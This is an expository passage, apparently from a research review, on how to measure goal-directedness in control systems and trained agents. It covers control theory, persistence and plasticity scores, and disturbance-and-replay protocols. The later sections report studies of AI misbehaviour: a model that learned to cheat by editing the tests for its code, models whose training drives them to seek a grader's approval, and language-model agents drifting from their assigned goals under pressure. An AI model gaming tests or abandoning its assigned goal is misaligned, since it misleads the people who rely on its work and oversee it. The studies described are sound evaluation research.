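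In Powers's model of behaviour, too, a higher control system acts by changing the set points of lower ones. In Marken's example, a driver keeps the car in its lane in order to get to work. The driver steers against gusts of wind, which shows that the car's position in the lane is being controlled. If a sign says that the road ahead is closed, the driver leaves the lane, which shows that staying in it is only a means. Another test is to offer the end without the means. If the driver's employer phones to offer a lift from the next lay-by, someone who wants only to get to work will probably pull over, whereas someone who enjoys the drive may not.

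Varying the tests matters more than their order, because one means can serve several ends. If the boiler also supplies the taps, the water may stay at 60 degrees however warm the room gets, and that temperature would look like an end in itself. The experimenter would have to meet the demand for both room heating and hot tap water before the water cooled. The higher loop may also be slow. If it adjusts the water's set point only once a day, 60 degrees would look like a fixed goal to anyone who watched for just an afternoon.

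Some variables appear to be partly controlled because they are means. Powers asked people to control something other than the position of a single cursor, and many kept two cursors level. Let *H* be the handle's effect, which moves the two cursors in opposite directions, and let D₁ and D₂ be their disturbances. Then

first cursor = D₁ + H

second cursor = D₂ − H

The cursors are level when H = (D₂ − D₁)/2, which puts both of them at (D₁ + D₂)/2. If a disturbance pushes the first cursor by 10 millimetres, the cursor ends up only 5 millimetres from where it was, as if a weak loop with a gain of 1 were controlling its position. But pushing only the second cursor by 10 millimetres also moves the first by 5. Someone trying to keep the first cursor still would have no reason to let that happen. The gap between the cursors stays at zero under both disturbances.

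"End" is a relative term. The driver goes to work to earn a living, and earns a living for other reasons. The test can show that a system controls one variable in order to control another. But an experimenter who finds no higher variable can conclude only that no disturbance so far has made the system stop controlling the highest one found.

### The test and the theory behind it

The test doesn't depend on most of what perceptual control theorists claim. In their theory, all purposeful behaviour is the control of perception, and Powers expected a human being to have hundreds of control systems at each of perhaps ten or twelve levels. Supporters also think that most experimental psychologists use the wrong method, because they look for the causes of behaviour and overlook what the behaviour controls. Yin writes that linear cause-and-effect explanations are always wrong for control systems.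 Few psychologists have agreed. Powers wrote in 1979 that a handful supported the theory, another handful opposed it and most ignored it.

Alphonse Chapanis, president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists in 1960, was an early opponent of such models. He called the servomechanism, an engineer's feedback device, a mere analogy and an oversimplified description of "certain restricted aspects of man's behavior". Powers replied that engineers had modelled the device on people. In the 1930s, engineers who wanted to automate a job such as keeping a meter at a given reading had to study what human operators did and then build something that imitated them. This is a good answer to the charge of mere analogy, but it doesn't show that feedback describes more than restricted aspects of behaviour, because the engineers copied people doing the kind of task to which feedback is best suited.

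Another critic suggested that Powers's subjects had memorised the disturbances, which at first were regular waves. Powers doubted this because the subjects couldn't see the disturbances, but he switched to random ones that would repeat only after 37,000 hours. The subjects still cancelled them. The objection improved the test, because subjects couldn't cancel random disturbances by replaying a learned sequence of movements.

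The most substantial disagreement is about prediction. Many movement researchers think that the brain uses a model of the body to calculate in advance what the muscles must do. Yin objects that the brain would then need to know the mass of each segment of the arm, the properties of the muscles and much else, all in real time, whereas a feedback loop needs only the error. Yin adds that a thermostat relying on weather predictions could not control a room's temperature, however powerful its computer. That goes too far, since the heating system with the outdoor thermometer can deal with a cold night. Flach also reports that a model in which the human operator uses an internal model of the vehicle fits tracking data over a wider range of frequencies than a simpler feedback model, although it has more adjustable parameters. People may well use both prediction and feedback.

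An experimenter can use the test without settling any of this. In his 1978 analysis, Powers classifies a system by whether its measured loop gain is zero, positive or negative, without first assuming that it controls anything. Someone who thinks perceptual control theory is wrong about most human behaviour can still disturb a variable, measure how far it moves and block a sensor.

But the test shares one difficulty with the theory. Marken notes that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by finding something in their own perception that corresponds to it. This is reasonable when a person studies a fielder, because both have human eyes and know what a ball is. A neural network that learned to act from raw images might control some combination of colours and edges that nobody has a word for. The network would still counteract disturbances to that combination, but an experimenter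 who tested only positions, speeds and distances might conclude that it controlled nothing.

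## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In a single trial, an agent either gets back to its goal or doesn't. To turn this into a score, a tester can repeat the trial and count the successes, or measure how directly the agent gets back. The tester also needs a baseline to compare the score with, such as what an agent without a goal would have done. Nagel suggested measuring the range of variations a system can cope with. Biologists, engineers and AI researchers have since proposed other scales, which can rank the same two agents differently.

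### Persistence and plasticity as formulas

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as an entity's bias towards the goal, beyond what chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

*N* is the number of moves the entity makes, and *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal. *R* is the probability that a random move would bring it closer. On an open line, *R* is one half, so the formula becomes P = 2G/N − 1. An entity that moves towards the goal 75 times out of 100 scores 0.5, one that always moves towards it scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0.

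The correction for chance matters near walls. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards food in the middle whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks movement the other way. In a corner where every possible move leads towards the goal, *R* is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so persistence is undefined.

Lee and McShea also calculate persistence separately for different distances. They imagine a blindfolded person in a large field, looking for a pizza that they can smell only within 10 metres. Beyond that distance the person's persistence is zero, and an average over the whole field would hide the difference between the two areas.

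This formula doesn't require the tester to push the entity. A push only moves it to a new place, so Lee and McShea measure its tendency to move towards the goal from wherever it is. Researchers can therefore use existing recordings of animals. But the agent that outputs "right" whatever it observes would get a perfect score for persistence towards the right-hand wall.

Plasticity depends on how quickly the entity's path lengthens as its starting point gets further from the goal:

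Q = 1 / slope

To find the slope, Lee and McShea group the runs by starting distance, take the median path length in each group, and fit a line to the medians. An entity that goes straight to the goal travels one extra metre for each extra metre of starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds 4 metres to the path, the slope is 4 and plasticity is 0.25. The baseline here is a perfectly direct route because random walkers' paths vary too much to give a stable slope.

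### Bacteria in a channel and a finger on a hot plate

The first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, then tumble and set off in a random direction. They swim longer before tumbling when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the recordings into half-second moves. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves, or 52.3%, went towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 when they placed the goal line 300 units from the end with the most chemical, and 0.50 at 100 units.

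In the second demonstration, a person felt for a hidden heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid. In each of 40 runs, the person started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until it reached the source. On average, the person noticed the heat from about four grid units (roughly 10 centimetres) away. At distances of three to four units, 85 of 120 moves (71%) went towards the source, compared with 44% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.48. At eight to nine units, persistence was 0.09. Plasticity was 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added 5.7 steps to the path.

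Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person showed the reverse. But they warn against comparing the two species because the experiments were so different. That difference also weakens the evidence for independence.

Their thought experiment about two people is a better argument. One person zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring them slightly closer, and so has high persistence and low plasticity. The other mostly makes small, aimless movements but occasionally strides straight towards the goal, and so has low persistence and high plasticity.

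The second person's steps have to differ in size because, if all steps on an open line are equal, the two measures are equal for any completed run. For example, a walker who starts 4 steps from the goal and reaches it in 10 takes 7 steps towards it and 3 away. Persistence is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and the starting distance divided by the path length is also 4/10 = 0.4.

The bacteria scored 0.04 on one measure and at least 0.5 on the other. Variation in the length of their moves may explain part of the gap, but a difference in sampling probably matters more. The persistence figures include bacteria that never reached the goal line, whereas the plasticity figures include only the small subset that reached it during the recording. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favours short paths, but they don't expect it to bias the slope, partly because outliers have little effect on medians. Using medians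 protects against a few odd values, but not against losing most of the long paths. Measuring only an AI agent's successful runs would create the same problem.

The measures assume that the goal is outside the entity, stays roughly where it is and attracts the entity, so they would not work for a rabbit running from a fox. They also require that the entity's own tendencies stay stable and that the tester know where the goal is. The space the entity moves through need not be physical. A thermostat, for example, moves a house through a range of temperatures.

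Lee and McShea set no threshold for counting a system as goal-directed, and they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Without that restriction, a marble sinking slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria.

### Slow disturbances and fast ones

Engineers can score a system by how much of a disturbance gets through. They treat a disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and calculate the result for each frequency with the *sensitivity function*:

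S = 1 / (1 + L)

*L* is the loop gain at that frequency. For the proportional heater, which responded at once, the fraction of the disturbance that got through was 1/(1 + G) at every frequency. In most real loops, the size and timing of the response change with frequency. *L* is a complex number that represents both, and the size of *S*, written |S|, measures how much of the disturbance gets through. An |S| of 0.1 means feedback reduces the disturbance to a tenth, while any value above 1 means feedback makes it worse. In *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, Johansson obtains *S* by dividing the disturbance's effect with feedback by its effect without feedback, so the baseline is the same system with its control disconnected.

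Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, work through a loop for which

|S| = ω² / √((1 − ω²)² + ω²)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. When a disturbance takes about a minute to rise and fall (ω = 0.1), only 1% of it gets through. When it takes about six seconds (ω = 1), all of it does. At about four and a half seconds (ω = 1.4), feedback makes it 15% larger. A tester who used only slow disturbances would consider this system nearly perfect, while one who used only the four-and-a-half-second wave would conclude that its control did harm.

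Such a weakness doesn't necessarily mean that the design is bad. The engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, for many loops, improvement at some frequencies requires deterioration at others:

∫ ln|S| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. The areas cancel if the system is linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, if the loop gain falls quickly enough at high frequencies, and if the system is not unstable without feedback. In the worked example the gain falls more slowly, so the reduction outweighs the amplification. For a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a broom balanced on a hand, the amplification must outweigh the reduction.

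Engineers can often accept poor performance at high frequencies because, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the disturbances that affect machines are typically slow. A single score for disturbance rejection depends on which frequencies the tester includes, so reporting the whole curve of rejection against frequency is safer. Even the curve can be misleading for a non-linear system, because an agent may correct a small push but not a large one.

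### Counting disturbances in bits

Many disturbances are discrete events rather than waves, such as when a coding agent finds that a file is missing or a password has changed. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) shows how to count such possibilities by treating regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player chooses a row, which represents a disturbance. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The entry where they meet is the outcome.

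Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a fixed response gives a different result for every disturbance. The number of different outcomes then can't be smaller than the number of rows divided by the number of columns. Ashby calls this the *law of requisite variety* and usually expresses it in logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

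Eight possible disturbances have 3 bits of variety and four possible responses have 2 bits, so at least 1 bit must remain, which means at least two different outcomes.

For example, suppose the weather can leave an unheated room at 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20 degrees, and the heater can add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The heater can bring the room to exactly 20 degrees in the four warmer cases and 12 in the four colder ones. No choice of settings would give the same temperature in all eight.

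But the people in the room would probably prefer the heater to run at full power in the four colder kinds of weather, which would give them 12, 14, 16 and 18 degrees. The room would then have five possible temperatures instead of two, but its average distance from 20 degrees would fall from 4 to 2.5. Variety is the number of different outcomes, so it doesn't measure how far they are from the target.

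Ashby compares two water-baths by their temperature records and prefers the one whose record gives no information about what disturbed it. This kind of comparison can be useful when the tester doesn't know the target. A bath that held steady at 60 degrees would do equally well by that standard, even if its buyer wanted 37.

The regulator also needs information about which disturbance is occurring. If the heater had four settings but could only distinguish cold weather from mild, it would use at most two of them and remove at most 1 bit.

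Some variety may disappear without any response. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes many different blows harmless, with a fencer who has to parry each one. If each outcome appears *k* times in every column, this passive protection removes a further log *k* from the minimum. In the example of eight disturbances and four responses, a *k* of 2 would remove the last bit, making a single outcome possible. A tester can measure the two kinds of protection separately by counting the outcomes with the agent's response held fixed, then counting again with the agent free to respond. An object that protects only passively, such as a bottle cap, would give the same count both times.

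Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects an often-cited stronger version of the law, that a regulator needs at least as many actions as there are disturbances. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it copes with a complex environment. The article attributes its success to variety that disappears without an active response. But the bacterium also acts repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions give 1,024 possible sequences, or 10 bits. A tester therefore has to specify whether a "response" is one action or a whole sequence of actions.

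Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a limited tautology. Ashby had already said that the law doesn't depend on experiment, because it only describes which arrangements of a table are possible. The law limits how well an agent can do, but doesn't show how well it actually does. For example, an agent that presses keys at random has highly varied responses, but it won't hold anything steady.

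### The region that leads to the target

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move to a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger region, even if something interferes on the way. Mathematicians call the larger region a *basin of attraction*. *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2021) defines a basin as the set of all starting points that arrive at the same final state. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer.

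In this account, a ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. The bottle cap isn't one, because nothing brings spilled water back into the bottle. Adding a robot that aims to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the ball's system more robust, since the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds new weaknesses, because a small change to the robot's memory could disable it or make it push the ball uphill. A robustness score therefore has to come with a list of the kinds of interference it covers.

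Flint applies the definition to the whole system, without dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. That avoids arguments about whether the liver in Filan's example is an optimiser. But someone testing a neural network wants to know what the network contributes, so they would also have to measure the basin with the network switched off or replaced.

The size of the basin relative to the target gives a score. If 1,024 states lead to the same 4 states, the system has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 256, or 8 bits. This score resembles Nagel's range, but it can cover many variables at once.

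The number of states depends on how the tester describes the system. Adding ten on-off switches that the system always turns off would multiply the number of starting states by 1,024 and raise the score by 10 bits, even if the switches did nothing else. Counting states also causes problems with continuous quantities, because there are infinitely many states. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a square-root program may finish in a neighbourhood of the answer that contains as many states as its basin, although it has clearly done some optimising. A tester can compare lengths or probabilities instead of counting states, but must then justify that choice.

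The score also misses some agents that protect what they already have. For example, an agent might work hard to stop anyone from changing a chess position, but not try to restore it once someone moves a piece. Its basin is no larger than its target, so it scores zero.

### Two agents that change places

Suppose two agents are placed in a long corridor with a target square. If the target is within five squares, the near-sighted agent walks straight to it; otherwise it stands still. The clumsy agent heads for the target from any distance, but a random quarter of its steps go the wrong way. Both stop when they reach the target. A tester starts each agent many times from each of 101 squares, with the target in the middle, and also pushes the agents off the target.

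| Measure | Near-sighted agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plasticity | 1 | About 0.5 |
| Back within 5 steps after a push of 3 squares | 100% | 66% |
| Back within 1,000 steps after a push of 10 squares | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Different resting places after pushes of 1 to 8 squares | 4 (2 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Starting squares that lead to the target | 11 of 101 | 101 of 101 |

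The near-sighted agent gets perfect scores for persistence and plasticity, although it fails to reach the goal from 90 of the 101 starting squares. Persistence counts only moves, and the agent makes none from those 90 squares. Plasticity counts only runs that reach the goal. The clumsy agent always reaches the goal but scores lower because of its mistakes on the way.

Changing the pushes is enough to reverse the ranking. The near-sighted agent does better with small pushes and a short time limit, and the clumsy agent does better with large pushes and a long one. Neither choice is wrong, but the tester should report the range of push sizes, how often each size occurred, and how much time the agent had to recover.

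Units can matter as much. A walker whose steps are independent, with 52% of them going towards the goal, has a persistence of 0.04. If an observer records its position only after every 101 steps, about 66% of the recorded moves go towards the goal and the persistence rises to 0.31, although the walker hasn't changed. In the heat experiment, Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. If the source was 3 squares across and 4 up, it was 5 units away, but even a perfect searcher needed 7 steps and could therefore score less than 1.

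The result also depends on which variable and baseline the tester chooses. The person searching for heat would look less persistent if the tester measured distance from the centre of the plate instead of distance from the source. The heater's stability factor would be 100 instead of 181 if the baseline were a heater stuck at one output. Scores based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, or on how much of its ability an agent uses, also need baselines.

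The measures are better reported separately, because the ranking of two agents can depend on which measures are averaged. For the two agents in the corridor, the average of persistence, plasticity and the share of successful starting squares is 0.70 for the near-sighted agent and 0.67 for the clumsy one. But persistence and plasticity are nearly the same measure here, because all the steps are equal. If the tester drops plasticity to avoid counting nearly the same thing twice, the averages become 0.55 and 0.75, and the clumsy agent scores higher. Someone who wanted to keep the agents away from the target would also need the separate scores, because moving the near-sighted agent six squares away is enough to stop it, whereas the clumsy agent will come back from any distance.

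## Testing trained neural agents with disturbances

The test for the controlled variable is easier to run on a trained network than on a person because a tester can copy the network and rewind its simulated world, which also makes some extra checks possible. Researchers have done most of the steps separately, often for other purposes.

### A protocol for a trained network

1. List the candidate goals, including the possibility that the agent has none.
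2. Freeze the network's weights.
3. Choose disturbances that did not occur in training.
4. Separate outcomes that always went together in training.
5. Block or falsify the observations that the agent would need for each candidate goal.
6. Replay the agent's recorded actions under the same disturbances.
7. Put an untrained network and a controller with a known goal through the same tests.
8. Report each result separately.

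The tester should write the list of candidates before seeing any results, because almost any results will suggest some goal in hindsight. Good candidates are things that earned reward, usually came with it or helped the agent get it. Many training methods also produce a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Further candidates come from situations where this estimate is high.

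Freezing the weights prevents the agent from learning during the test. Otherwise an agent that couldn't correct a push at first might learn to, and the tester would be measuring a different agent by the end. Using disturbances that were absent from training ensures that the agent can't rely on responses it learned specifically for them.

An unfamiliar disturbance must still leave the goal reachable, which is one reason to include a controller with a known goal in the test. If a program written to reach the target also fails to recover from a push, the network's failure is poor evidence about its goal. Testers can also use the known controller to check whether the test works, since it should identify the goal they gave the controller.

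The untrained network has the same design but random weights, so it shows what happens without any learned behaviour. If the floor slopes towards the target, an agent with the untrained network will probably end up there too.

### Replaying the agent's own actions

To measure correction, the tester needs to know what the disturbance would have done if the agent had not responded to it. Switching the agent off is a poor substitute, because it also removes everything the agent was already doing. Instead, the tester can record the agent's actions in an undisturbed run, then repeat the run with the disturbance while feeding in the recorded actions. The replay is open-loop by construction. Let the error be how far the disturbance moves the candidate variable from its value in the undisturbed run. Then

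correction = 1 − (error with the live agent) / (error with the replayed actions)

In the heating example, the recorded output is 18 degrees. If the tester replays it during a warm spell that adds 10 degrees, the room warms by 10 degrees. With the live heater, it warms by only 1 degree, so the heater's correction is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. A correction of 0 means the agent did no better than its recording, and a negative correction means its response made things worse.

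The agent that outputs "right" whatever it observes scores 0. Its recorded actions are all "right", so after a push the replayed agent moves back towards the wall as fast as the live one. Replay also distinguishes the stiff spring from the soft spring with a motor, although the two responded identically to every push. Replaying the motor's recorded force lets a push move the soft spring by the full amount, whereas the stiff spring has no output to record. The method needs a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and a neural agent's actions provide one.

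Replay works less well for unstable systems. A pole balanced on a cart will fall during almost any replay, however small the push, so every controller that keeps it up scores close to 1. Replay can also be unfair to software agents. If a tester inserts ten lines at the top of a file, a recorded command to edit line 40 will change the wrong line, and the replay will fail for a trivial reason. Changing a value in the file would be a better disturbance, because the recorded commands would still make sense.

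A high score shows that the agent changed its actions and that the change helped, but the tester still has to block or falsify observations to find out which ones the agent used.

### A worked example on a grid

Langosco and colleagues used a small grid to distinguish policies that find the goal wherever it is, policies that go to its old position, and policies that have memorised a path. The example here uses a similar grid and invented percentages to show how the steps fit together.

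The grid has 9 columns and 9 rows, counted from the bottom left. In training, the network always starts at (1, 1) and earns reward for standing on a flag, which is always at (6, 6). Its inputs are its position, the flag's position and any walls beside it, and at each step it moves one square or stays put. After training, it alternates between moving right and moving up until it reaches (6, 6), where it stays.

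The tester lists four candidate explanations: the network is trying to reach the flag, trying to reach the square (6, 6), trying to go as far up and right as possible, or following a memorised list of moves with no goal. The undisturbed run counts against the third, since the network stops well short of the corner. The tester freezes the weights and runs many copies of the network under each condition, for 30 moves each.

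| Test | Result counted | Network | Replayed moves | Program that steps towards (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Ends at (6, 6) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flag moved to (2, 8) | Ends at (6, 6) | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Push of two squares | Ends at (6, 6) | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Start moved to (3, 1) | Ends at (6, 6) | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Column reading raised by 2 | Ends at (4, 6) | 90% | 0% | 100% |
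| L-shaped wall in the way | Ends at (6, 6) | 38% | 0% | 0% |

When the tester moves the flag, the network still goes to the flag's old square, (6, 6). The replayed moves end there too, so this result could equally come from a memorised list of moves. Pushing the network rules out that explanation. When the tester shifts it two squares in some direction after four moves, the replayed moves end two squares from (6, 6), but the network nearly always gets back to that square.

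Starting the network at (3, 1) tests a candidate goal that wasn't on the original list. A network with a memory might be aiming for the square five columns and five rows from wherever it began. If so, it would now stop at (8, 6), but it stops at (6, 6), which rules out that goal.

The false reading shows whether the network uses its position reading to reach (6, 6). If the network acts to make that reading equal (6, 6), it should stop in column 4 when the tester adds 2 to the column reading, and it usually does. An untrained network produces the counted result in at most 2% of runs on any test.

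The wall blocks movement right and up, so the network has to move away from its target to get round it. The program never does this and always gets stuck, even though its goal is known. A score of 0 would therefore not have been evidence against the network having a goal. The network's score of 38% shows that it can sometimes find another route.

The tester can conclude that the network is trying to reach a particular square, which it locates using its position reading. The network reliably corrects for small pushes but gets around obstacles less than half the time. If its developers wanted it to collect flags, they have trained a competent agent with the wrong goal.

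### Poles, a reactor and a four-legged walker

Engineers disturb trained controllers to find out how much disturbance the controllers can withstand. They choose the goal in advance and score the controller by how closely it keeps to that goal. The following experiments in physical control are robustness or performance studies, so using them as evidence about goal-directedness reinterprets them.

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained controllers, without disturbances, to balance a pole on a cart. They then disturbed the force on the cart, disturbed the controller's readings, or tapped the pole, using random noise, sudden steps, brief impulses and repeating waves. Each result was an average over 25 runs of up to 250 steps. The controllers coped best with disturbances to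 the force on the cart. One trained with PPO, a common method, kept an almost perfect score under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons. Methods designed for robustness did not do consistently better than ordinary ones.

The scores for false readings are harder to interpret as evidence about goals. If the position reading is off by half a metre, a controller that keeps that reading exactly at the centre will hold the cart half a metre from the true centre and lose points. In a test for the controlled variable, the same shift would be evidence of control. Other false readings do destabilise the cart, so a tester would have to look at where the cart went as well as its score.

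The shape of the disturbance mattered too. A false reading lasting two steps had little effect even when it was very large, but repeating waves in the readings soon reduced the scores to almost nothing. Someone who tried only the brief false reading might have concluded that the controllers ignored their sensors.

In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) built feedback into the agent. Their neural network sets the gains of a standard controller, which calculates the action from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The task was to hold the concentration of a product in a simulated reactor at a set point. When the researchers changed the concentration of the feed without giving the agent a measurement of it, this hybrid scored −1.38, while a plain network that chose actions directly scored −1.76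 (closer to zero is better). The plain network missed the set point both before and after the change. Bloor and colleagues describe its policy as a compromise, which suggests that it suited average conditions instead of correcting for the actual ones.

The feed concentration in that test was 1.75, and the agents had trained on 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, so the disturbance was new but within the range they had trained on. In a harder test, the target product concentration was near the reactor's maximum. There, extra heat starts to destroy the product instead of making more of it, so a correction in the usual direction can increase the error. The hybrid scored −4.04 and a standard controller with fixed gains scored −6.81, and both became unstable. The standard controller had a known set point, so instability alone doesn't show that a controller has no goal. After the researchers extended the hybrid's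 training to this region, it scored −2.07.

In the most recent of these studies, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, Dubnov (2026) trained controllers for a simulated four-limbed walker without disturbances, froze them, and then disabled a limb, made a limb slip, or cut off a weak central steering signal. In one design each limb sensed its own force, and in the other it sensed the forces of the other three limbs.

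| Disturbance | Late path error, own sensor | Late path error, other limbs' sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Steering signal cut | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| One limb slips | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| One limb lost | 2.19 | 1.50 |
| One limb lost and steering signal cut | 2.40 | 1.61 |

The error is the walker's average distance, late in the run, from where it should have been. Information about the other limbs reduced the error when a limb failed but made almost no difference when only the steering signal failed. This suggests that the remaining limbs used the information to compensate. Replaying the recorded limb commands would show how much they compensated. The evidence about neural agents is indirect because the controller is a set of tuned gains and sensor weights, not a deep network.

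Dubnov also used a control that would suit the protocol. A separate model predicted each limb's commands from the messages the limb received, and Dubnov then shuffled the messages so that they no longer lined up in time with the commands. Shuffling removes the useful timing but keeps the messages realistic, whereas blanking them gives the agent an input it may never have encountered. Dubnov shuffled only the predictor's messages, but a tester could do the same to the live agent's.

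### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues designed their CoinRun experiments to find out which goal an agent had learned. They didn't measure how strongly it pursued that goal, but the experiments are a good example of how to separate outcomes that occurred together in training.

Without a baseline, a success rate can make an agent seem more interested in a goal than it is. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The study suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline by treating the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that baseline, so the coin may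 have influenced it slightly.

To distinguish the goal "move right" from "move to the wall", the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Relying on the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer, since they were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, near where the coin had been in training. The coin itself made no significant difference to the estimates.

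Another of their games separated a means, collecting keys, from an end, opening chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

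These tests show where an agent goes when its training no longer determines the destination, but not how well it would recover from being pushed off course. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was just pressing "right" by default, a tester could add a ledge that the agent can reach only by first going left.

The distance between two outcomes during training also matters. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level afterwards. A tester needs to know the training levels in some detail, because a little variation in them can remove the ambiguity the test was meant to resolve.

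### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for one particular goal, reward-seeking. They changed what the model believed the grader wanted, because a tester can't change a grader's wishes directly, as one can move a coin across the screen. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the full protocol.

Besides the choice between honesty and finishing the task, they used preferences that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. An early version of the test failed because it taught a model only one party's preference, and the model treated the other parties' preferences as the same. For example, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given text saying that European law required a certain style, it treated that style as the leadership's preference too. The final version therefore uses two parties with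 conflicting preferences.

The researchers checked the method on models with known goals. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version less successfully, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That's plausible, but it also means the test could miss a weak preference for users.

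The main experiment covered four stages of o3's training and 14 coding evaluations. For each stage, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering every pairing of grader, users, leadership and an invented European law. The grader's average influence grew during training, whichever party opposed it. The gap between the two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader, which helps rule out the possibility that later versions were simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind.

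The method also worked on models that other people had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for its code. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15.

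This test breaks the rule about frozen weights, since training on the documents changes them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would leave the weights unchanged, but the model might not believe them or might recognise a test. The researchers have to assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and they did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked. If the method found no gap in a new model, that might be because the model had not adopted the beliefs.

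The model also gives up nothing by switching from one kind of quotation mark to the other, so the result shows whose wishes it follows when the choice is trivial, but not how much it would do to satisfy them. Breaking a promise is better evidence of that, and overcoming a series of obstacles to the grader's approval would be better still.

### Language-model agents under pressure

The interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024) set out to measure goal-directedness, which it defined as the ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome. In one game, the model made business decisions to maximise profit, and some tasks included distractions such as managers who expected it to make losses. Choosing at random scored about 0.5, because a score of 0 would require making the worst choice every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than random and GPT-4o scored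 higher still, except where the most profitable choice was illegal or against the company's values. A low score in those cases may reflect a competing goal rather than the lack of a goal.

Later studies have concentrated on *goal drift*, the tendency of an agent to depart from its assigned goal over time. They test one aspect of goal-directedness, persistence under pressure, and the goal comes from the instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions named one goal, such as reducing emissions, while emails and news articles argued for another, such as profit. The researchers scored drift as

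drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its goal. The subscript *b* marks an undisturbed baseline run and *e* the run under pressure. If pressure reduces the share from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

When the instructions told the agents to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced these scores. But the agents did worse when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues suggest that an agent under pressure alone can stay on course by repeating its earlier choices. That would be open-loop behaviour, so staying on course under pressure is weak evidence that an agent is correcting anything.

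They tested this explanation by filling the agent's history with meaningless responses, and drift increased with the number of these responses. Replacing the history with a single filler message of the same length had much less effect. They regard the evidence for imitation as only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. To disturb these models, the researchers let a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, drift for 30 steps and then gave each newer model its portfolio and message history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. They scored the current portfolio rather than the total of all past investments,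 so an agent that fully recovered could return to a drift score of zero.

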